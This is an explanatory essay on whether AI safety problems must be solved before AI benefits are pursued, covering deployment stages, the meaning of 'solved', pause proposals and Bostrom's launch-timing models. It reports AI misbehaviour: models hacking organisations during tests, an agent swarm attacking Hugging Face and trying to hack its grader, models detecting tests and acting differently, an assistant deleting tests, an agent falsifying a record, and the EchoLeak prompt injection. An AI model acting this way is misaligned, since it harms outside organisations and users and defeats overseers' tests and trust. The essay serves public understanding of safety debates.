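# Whether AI safety problems must be solved before AI's benefits are pursued

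## What would it mean to solve AI safety problems first?

AI safety is research and engineering aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Almost everyone who builds advanced AI agrees that this work matters, but people disagree about whether it must come first. Some argue that developers should not build or release more capable systems until they have solved the known problems of safety, reliability and privacy. Others argue that developers learn to solve those problems largely by putting systems into use, and that delay deprives people of benefits they need, such as new treatments and better defences against hackers.

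The question is pressing in late 2026 because leading developers that long defended steady release are now delaying training and releases. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training of its most capable models in September, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

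Both "solve" and "first" are ambiguous in the phrase "solve safety first." People mean different things by "solved," and a developer can wait at any of several points between the first research and the public launch.

### Where a developer can wait

Developing a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far, begins with research into designs and methods. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model then learns to predict text and other data. This can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. In later training, called post-training or fine-tuning, people score the model's answers, for instance, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind that scored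 well. Internal tests and outside audits follow. The developer may then use the model inside the company (internal use), give it to selected organisations or testers (limited release), or offer it to the public or any paying customer (general release).

| Where the developer waits | What the public goes without | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Every later system that the research would have made possible, and any safety methods that would have come with it | Harm from models already in use; progress by other developers |
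| Pretraining | The next model, for roughly as long as the wait lasts | The same, plus whatever further training adds to existing models |
| Later training | Improvements to a model that already exists, including training that would make it behave better | The same, plus theft of the pretrained model |
| Internal use | Little directly, though products arrive later if the model would have sped up the company's work | The same, plus accidents during training and tests |
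| Limited release | Early use by, say, hospitals or security teams, and what they would have found out about its faults | The same, plus whatever the model does inside the company |
| General release | Use by everyone outside the selected group | The same, plus misuse and mistakes within that group |

The list of remaining risks grows towards the bottom because the model already exists by then. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents reported in 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking skills. Meta's Muse model got onto the internet through a misconfigured test and hacked another company. All of these breaches came out of testing, so delaying release alone would not have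 prevented them.

Waiting at pretraining avoids more, but it does not stop capabilities from improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a large international team of researchers, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to answer a question. A company that postpones its next pretraining run by six weeks can therefore keep making its current models stronger in the meantime. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted the delay to give it time to improve alignment and secure its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, even if the company has not released it.

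Internal use of models is easy to overlook because customers don't see it, but it matters, since developers now use their models to help build the next ones. Lotz wrote that Anthropic plans an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants a law that would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. The public loses almost nothing from a 14-day wait. But the wait covers only capability research, so the company could still use the model for other work from the first day.

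Limited release divides a model's benefits as well as its risks, since organisations with early access benefit before everyone else. Developers do not always choose to limit a release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers after US officials judged the model's capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models.

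### What has to be solved

Safety is the broadest of the basic terms. It means keeping the harm a system does, or helps someone do, acceptably low. An everyday failure is a chatbot writing a fraudster a flawless letter that appears to come from someone's bank.

Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. For example, an assistant is poorly aligned if a programmer asks it to make a program pass its tests and it deletes the tests.

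Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is supposed to do, across repeated attempts and changed conditions. It differs from capability, which is what a system can do at its best. An assistant that adds up a folder of receipts correctly on Monday but gets a different total from the same folder on Tuesday is capable of the task but not reliable at it.

Privacy protection means preventing the exposure or unauthorised use of personal data in training sets, conversations and connected accounts. In an everyday failure, an email assistant might draft a note to a colleague that mentions a diagnosis it found in a message from the user's doctor.

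Alignment and reliability are the pair people most often confuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) divides the work into defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified, which helps distinguish the two. The receipts failure shows up at verification, because the specification calls for the right total and the assistant sometimes gets it wrong. The deleted tests trace back to how the purpose was defined, because "Make the tests pass" was a poor statement of what the programmer wanted. An assistant that deleted the tests every time would be perfectly reliable by that standard, so checking it more often against the same instruction would not reveal the problem.

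Progress on one problem also does not bring progress on the others. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, models now produce fewer hallucinations (confident false statements). Over the same period, some models became able to tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes any safety claim based on tests harder to trust.

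### What counts as solved

Suppose a clinic tests an AI assistant that decides which callers need to see a doctor the same day. The assistant misjudges 2 calls in 100, while the nurses who do the job now misjudge 4. Has the clinic solved the safety problem?

If solving AI safety means proving that a system cannot fail, it will never be solved. Mathematicians can prove that a short program never divides by zero because both the program and the failure have exact definitions. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer, and nobody can list every situation a general-purpose assistant will meet. Amodei (2026) writes of the whole field in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero." Proof is possible only for narrow parts of the problem. For example, a company that never stored a conversation cannot later leak it from its archive. Requiring proof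 for a whole frontier model before release would in effect prevent its release.

If "solved" means shown to fall below an agreed level of risk, the verdict on the clinic's assistant depends on the level. It passes if the limit is 3 errors in 100 and fails if the limit is 1 in 100. Someone with the standing to do so has to set that limit, and someone has to produce the evidence. The rarer the failure, the more trials that takes. With a true failure rate *p*, the chance of seeing *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support, at the usual 95% confidence, only the claim that the system fails less than about once in 100 uses. A claim of less than once in a million needs about 3 million such trials, all representative of real use, and they may not be representative if the model can recognise a test.

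Evidence about safety can also be inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released them with additional safeguards. Under a stricter reading of "shown", the companies would have held those models back until the tests gave a clear answer.

The third meaning is that the system is no worse than what it replaces. By that standard the clinic's assistant is ready today, and the nurses make two extra mistakes for every hundred calls they continue to judge alone. Developers have used similar comparisons for much more serious risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to capability, put a model on the lower of two danger levels if its instructions for biological weapons were unreliable and no more detailed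 than an internet search, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). But equal average error rates can hide a risk of much worse bad days, because two nurses tend to make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a model can make the same one. Some dangers also have no existing equivalent to compare against, such as a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or code) attacking computers on their own initiative. For those, people have to fall back on agreeing on a level of risk.

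Whether safety must come before the benefits therefore depends heavily on which meaning is used. Under the first, requiring safety first means that the benefits never arrive. Under the third, many everyday systems already qualify, and holding them back does harm. The serious disagreement is mostly about where the second meaning's limit should be set and what evidence would show that a system is under it.

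### Who holds what

People who want to solve safety problems first focus on the worst outcomes. They argue that if a system far more capable than people escaped human control, nobody could recall it and try again, so researchers must finish the essential safety work before anyone builds one. Two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, take this view. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Supporters of this view want the delay to apply to research and pretraining. Present users need not lose anything, because treaty proposals along these lines would cap the scale of training and leave current applications running.

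OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the best-known defender of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive, somewhat stronger systems in order to learn from their use and correct them. OpenAI once hesitated to publish the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced in retrospect but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the reasoning was that many users would expose flaws quickly and get used to the technology along the way. This works for flaws that people can notice and repair after release, but Altman also expects periods in which OpenAI and others will have to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems before going further.

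A view between these two is that developers may advance only when they have met stated safeguards. Its most prominent holder, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study in the time gained. He thinks today's models give them plenty. He still rejects a halt and asks for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. The law he proposes would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted by WPXI). OpenAI has moved the same way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common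 limits that developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, and that Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

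A rule of this kind is only as strict as its thresholds, and most of those have not yet been set. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised the more basic objection that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how Anthropic would notice if the belief were wrong.

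## Why might capability progress have to wait?

People who want capability progress to wait have different reasons. Some fear a failure that nobody could undo. Others object that companies are exposing people to risks they never agreed to. The makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, think the AI agents now on sale are not good enough for the access they need. These reasons support different kinds of waiting. Signal's objection, for example, is a reason to keep an agent out of people's phones, but is not by itself a reason to stop a training run.

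### Failures that nobody can undo

Engineers have made many dangerous machines safe by learning from accidents. When boilers burst, for example, investigators worked out why, and engineers built better ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this method fails for AI above a certain level of ability. One of his examples is a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. If such a system has the wrong goals, he expects it to kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. In his view, developers can experiment on weaker systems, but what they learn has to work the first time they run a dangerous one.

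Developers train good behaviour by watching what a model does and adjusting it when it does something bad. They cannot do that with behaviour that would kill them, so they have to train weak systems and rely on the results carrying over to strong ones. Yudkowsky doubts that they will, because a stronger system has options that a weaker one never had, such as a real chance of overpowering its operators. Some problems may also stay hidden until late. His example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its trainers. If that problem appears at about the average time, roughly half of the others will appear only after it.

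He sets a low bar for success, in that he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible, and expects that researchers would achieve it if they had a century and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the book sets out the basic case, tells a fictional story of how disaster might happen, and discusses what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and no climber can see where the top is.

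The online review *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* disputes that there is a single threshold of AI capability beyond which failure is fatal. It argues that experience with AI so far does not point to one, and complains that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. If capability rises gradually, each model differs only a little from the one before, so developers need to apply what they learn from each model only to a slightly different one. A commenter replied that small steps do not remove the gap between failures that people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observers.

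The commenter is right that someone must eventually rely on a lesson that nobody has been able to test, but that doesn't settle how likely the lesson is to fail. Twenty small steps that went well are some reason to trust the next one, unless the next system is the first that could defeat its makers and so the first with a reason to try. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven and said it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A person who is unsure about all three can still think waiting is worthwhile, because the loss would be permanent. How long it is worth waiting then depends on how likely that loss is and what people would lose by delaying.

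### Capability that outruns understanding

The speed of progress is a separate worry, and it applies even if developers get many attempts. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, pointed out that AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By September, in his first essay on pacing, he thought progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He wrote that, left unchecked, this process could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their systems.

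Amodei's main evidence is an incident from July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that the next swarm, being more capable, could do far more harm even if it behaved no worse. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, alignment has to keep improving just to stop the danger from growing.

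But AI might speed up safety research as well. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If models helped safety researchers as much as they help everyone else in a laboratory, understanding could keep up with capabilities without delaying them.

One reason to doubt this is that safety research is harder to check than capability research. An engineer can test a model's suggestion for speeding up a program by timing the program. No such quick test exists for a suggestion about keeping the model's successor honest in situations that nobody can stage, and that suggestion comes from the kind of system whose honesty is in question. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the companies' plans for using AI in this way "nebulous". Even allowing for those plans, he does not think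 researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. Both positions are forecasts, and although dozens of benchmarks measure capability, nobody has a good measure of how fast researchers' understanding grows.

### Harms to people who did not agree to them

A company that trains a model with a small chance of catastrophe imposes that risk on everyone, including people who will never use the model, without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The institute again objected that companies were going ahead without broad public consent when it announced its statement on superintelligence two years later, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. A commenter on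 plex's forum post about the statement, *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), quoted a poll in which 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI to wait for proof that it was safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

Delaying AI also harms people who did not agree to the delay. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients in that position have no more say over a pause than the public has over a training run. If everyone affected had to consent, nobody could build the technology or delay it.

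Defenders of the consent argument can answer that a legitimate decision requires a procedure in which both the patients and the people at risk have a voice, not everyone's agreement, and that a company's board is not such a procedure. This answer is good, but it changes what the argument supports. A legislature that heard both groups might choose to go fast. The argument is then about who decides, and it favours waiting only until somebody with the standing to decide has done so. The poll does not settle the matter either, since people who want proof before anyone builds superhuman AI may feel differently about a model that reads X-rays.

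### Before a technology becomes entrenched

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that both sides of this dispute can use. A technology is cheap to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Advocates of waiting argue that changes are much harder to make late than early. Recall, a Windows feature, takes a screenshot every few seconds to build a searchable record of what the user has done. When Microsoft announced it in 2024, security researchers protested so strongly that the company delayed the launch until 2025, made the feature optional and required a fingerprint or face check to use it. These changes were easier to make because no customer depended on Recall yet. Prompt injection,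 an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read, is much harder to deal with. Language models receive the user's instructions and the material they are working on as the same kind of text and cannot reliably distinguish them, and companies have already built many products on models with this weakness.

The case for waiting is weaker because people know little about a technology early on, and those who try to fix it before anyone uses it often fix the wrong thing. OpenAI's hesitation to release GPT-2, which Altman now considers misplaced, is a mild example. The company would not necessarily have learned which of its fears were justified if it had waited longer.

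Collingridge concluded that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer decisions they can reverse and keep the technology flexible enough that mistakes are easy to correct. Applied to AI, his advice favours a limited release that the developer can withdraw over a long halt or a launch to everyone at once. Publishing a model's weights fits this advice worst, because nobody can recall the copies. But the advice works only if people survive their mistakes, so it will not reassure anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument.

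### Agents that read private messages

Signal's case against current AI agents does not depend on assumptions about superintelligence. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and its vice president of strategy and global affairs, Udbhav Tiwari, made the case in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. A transcript appears in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*.

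They argue first that an agent needs access to private data. To book a trip from Paris to Berlin, it might make hundreds of requests involving the user's bank account, calendar, airline account and identity documents. Access to more data makes the agent more useful but also a greater threat to privacy. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, but an agent built into the operating system can read them on the screen after the phone has decrypted them. Whittaker told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that such access "nullifies our reason for being."

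An attacker can then use the agent against its user. Tiwari described EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that began with an ordinary-looking email, which the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot to summarise unread mail, it read hidden instructions in the email that could make it send private data to the attacker's server.

Agents also make mistakes without any attacker. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, which Whittaker considers generous, its chance of completing a 30-step task without an error is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices and repairs one, so it underestimates agents that check their own work. An agent that can't repair its errors would need to get about 99.8% of steps right to finish 95% of such tasks. Whittaker also cited a test at Carnegie Mellon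 University in which the best models failed about 70% of simulated office tasks, though those models are now old and the figure is weak evidence about current ones. In one case, an agent could not find the employee it was supposed to message, so it tried to give another employee that person's name. This would have left the company with a false record, whereas stopping would only have left the task unfinished.

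Whittaker does not think asking permission solves the problem, because a system that stops to ask at every step is hardly an agent. She compares consenting to an agent with letting plumbers into the house when they insist on keeping a copy of the keys and letting in anyone they like.

Signal asks companies to stop "reckless deployment", to keep agents out of any app whose developer has not opted in, and to give users a readable log of what an agent has done. *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a conference abstract by Tiwari and Whittaker, adds demands for separate permissions for each app and protection for researchers who look for flaws. None of these demands requires anyone to stop training models. LeVasseur (2026), in her own piece of the same title, supports the demands but doubts that logs will help much, because users may be overwhelmed by them.

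Companies answer that people can choose and that engineers can protect the data. Meta told Nolan that its AI features in messaging apps run only when users choose them, and that its assistant can read only the messages people send it. Apple wants Siri to draw on a person's email, texts and schedule. *Apple’s Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) reports that Apple presents Private Cloud Compute, its service for running models privately, as the way to protect this data.

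Meta's rule limits what the assistant sees, but one person can share a conversation without the others agreeing to it. People also choose badly what access to give. When an agent program called OpenClaw spread in early 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus warned that users were giving such agents full access to their passwords and databases (Fortune, 2026). Whittaker said in the talk that an agent allowed to use data in protected storage can still leak it. Restricting the agent to email, for example, would make it safer but would prevent it from doing most of what the companies advertise.

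She and Tiwari admitted that they had no solution to the underlying problem. So if agents must wait until they are reliable and private, one that only sorts receipts might be ready soon, while one with access to a person's whole digital life might not be ready for a very long time.

### What the open letters asked for

The open letter published on 22 March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not ban AI research in general or products already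 on the market.

The letter contained no explicit test for resuming. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols was supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The footnote to that phrase cites an international principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is easier to meet than the criminal standard of proof that the wording suggests. More generally, the signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and they wanted stronger grounds for that confidence where more was at stake.

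No leading developer paused. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute (2023) pointed instead to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House.

The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause sought by the 2023 letter. The ban is narrower than the pause in one respect, because it would cover only systems far beyond today's, whereas the letter would have stopped the next round of training at once.

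The statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would measure public support. A deeper difficulty is that, under the ban, all the evidence for a scientific consensus would have to come from weaker systems, which Yudkowsky argues may not show the problems that matter. Scientists who agree with him might never join the consensus, while those who trust gradual progress might join too early.

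### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei always objected to the 2023 proposal on practical grounds, questioning what people would do with the extra time. He writes that studying alignment on the weak models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This objection is serious and applies well beyond 2023. The value of a delay depends on how much researchers can learn during it, and they can learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones. If governments and companies will accept only a limited amount of delay, they should save it for when researchers can learn the most. A pause in 2023 could even have done harm by using up the public's patience before there was much to study.

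But some uses of a pause do not depend on strong models. The letter also called for new regulators, auditors, liability rules and public money for safety research, all of which take years to set up. If political institutions are as slow as Amodei says, they had reason to start early. He also counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now. The objection is therefore strong against pausing in 2023 to do alignment experiments, but weaker against pausing to build institutions.

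For 2026 he gives the opposite answer, because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. He believes that if developers had one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent them on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to gain that time without a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

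The AI Futures Project, best known for its forecast *AI 2027*, agrees that time is now valuable but thinks that far more of it is needed. Lifland writes for the group that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US government should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they can without losing. The goal is to prevent anyone from building AI that threatens human existence until researchers know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Lifland expects this to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a deal is probably necessary.

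He also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would gain. Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait. In the group's model, if that wait began in January 2027 and covered every improved AI system, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

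These are median results with wide uncertainty, from a group that favours a pause. But even if the true delays were twice as long, the waiting periods alone would not provide the one or two years that Amodei says would make a large difference. Most of that time would have to come from the capability thresholds in his proposed law. Lifland doubts that these thresholds are the best tool and would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

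Both sides can only guess how many years are needed, since nobody can say how long an unsolved research problem will take. A pause also gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that if the leading developers all held back, this would only postpone the danger, because weaker and weaker groups would become able to build the same systems unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

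Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant country and company. If he would, his real objection to pausing is that rivals would not stop. Otherwise, he has to defend going ahead regardless of what China does, based on AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely.

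## What does waiting cost, and how long would it pay to wait?

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends partly on what people lose while it lasts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, has not withdrawn those warnings, but he now stresses that doing without superintelligence is also deadly, since ageing and disease will otherwise kill nearly everyone alive today. If superintelligent AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, tens of millions of people would die for every year it was delayed.

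### What people lose by waiting

Bostrom gives no source for his figure, but it comes to 62 million deaths a year, which fits ordinary population statistics. It is uncertain how many of those deaths AI would prevent, and how soon. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence would probably not cut death rates quickly, because new treatments go through long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. So 62 million is an upper limit on the lives lost per year of delay, and it applies only to delays in superintelligence itself.

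A pause can also delay the benefits by less time than it lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining holds up dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If so, it should hold up medical benefits by about as little, since they presumably depend on much the same capabilities. Multiplying 170,000 deaths a day by the full six weeks, which gives about 7 million, would therefore probably overstate the lives lost to the delay. Claims about particular products, such as how many lives self-driving cars might save, are easier to check because people can count crashes.

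Customers would lose services as well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers what would happen if developers put all their resources into safety research for seven and a half months to a year before continuing development. Customers would lose between 4% and 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years. Most of the loss would come early, and in the version with the largest loss, customers would get nothing for 30 months. Gan derives these figures from a hypothetical scenario, not from customer data.

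The losses would also fall unevenly, because a healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years for a cure for ageing but many 80-year-olds cannot. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should move faster. He rejects the view that people who have already lived seventy years lose little by dying, citing a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

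### How a 97% risk can look acceptable

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The patient may die on the operating table, but refusing the operation is no safer in the long run. His simplest model puts this into an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, *L*₀ the number of years people can expect to live without it, and *L*₁ the number they can expect if the launch goes well. Launching increases life expectancy if

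(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years by subtracting the global median age (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. For *L*₁, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. The inequality then holds as long as *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A successful launch would give people 35 times as many years, so a 1-in-35 chance of success is enough to break even.

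This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life before it, the limit would rise to 67%.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk or any other particular risk. The inequality compares launching now with never launching, and nobody has to choose between those two. It also counts only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations for later work and warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Nobody controls the launch date, and trying to change it could backfire, for example by moving work to less scrupulous developers or by turning a short moratorium into a permanent ban.

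### How long Bostrom would wait

His next model lets people choose the date. Until the launch, they die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives them 40 years on average. Meanwhile, safety work reduces the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year. The best date is the one that gives people the longest expected lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best waiting times for many combinations, including these:

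| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

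A long wait makes sense only if safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very quickly, a short wait removes most of the danger, and if it hardly improves, people die during a wait that makes the launch little safer. Even at the best time to launch, the risk can be extremely high. If risk falls by 10% a year, the chance of killing everyone is still about 19% at that point.

However, this model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At a death rate of 2.5%, about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual figure of 62 million. Most people have a low risk of dying soon and a high risk much later, so they can have 40 years left on average without many of them dying in the next ten. With a death rate of 1% a year, which is closer to the real rate for the coming decade, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of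 more than eight years instead of the eight months in the table.

Bostrom then adds other considerations, which change the answer widely when safety improves slowly. Take a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year. Under the basic model, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the distant centuries count for little and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately again. If people also value each extra decade of life less than the one before, the best wait is about four years. When safety improves by 50% a year, all four versions give a wait of between three and four years. Bostrom considers his overall pattern robust, and it is robust when safety improves quickly.

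Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a model in which the speed of safety work changes. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system is built, and then they can study the system itself and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

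If the system were ready today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would last 1.3 years, during which the risk would fall by nearly half. At a 5% risk, the best pause would last 3.6 months. If the system were five years away, carried a 20% risk and could be built sooner, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

Those pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes that a brief burst of productive safety work slows down, so his advice to pause briefly depends on that assumption. He has no measurements to support the rates he chose. This version of the model also assumes that all of AI's danger comes at launch, so a finished system does no harm while researchers study it. But developers would have to keep a superintelligent system under control during months of testing, and this year several companies' models broke out of tests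 and attacked other organisations.

Bostrom also considers a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is but can learn from tests. The initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan then depends on the test results instead of setting a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The gains are modest because these tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be smaller if the system could recognise tests and behave well during them.

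### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked that Bostrom left out future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the enormous number of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy conclusions the paper encourages readers to draw.

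Bostrom has replied to such critics that he does not hold the person-affecting view as a complete ethical position. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position and so worth working out separately. That approach is reasonable, and he states the restriction in the paper's subtitle. But Häggström has a point about how people will use the paper, because they can easily repeat the surgery comparison and the advice to be swift without mentioning the restriction.

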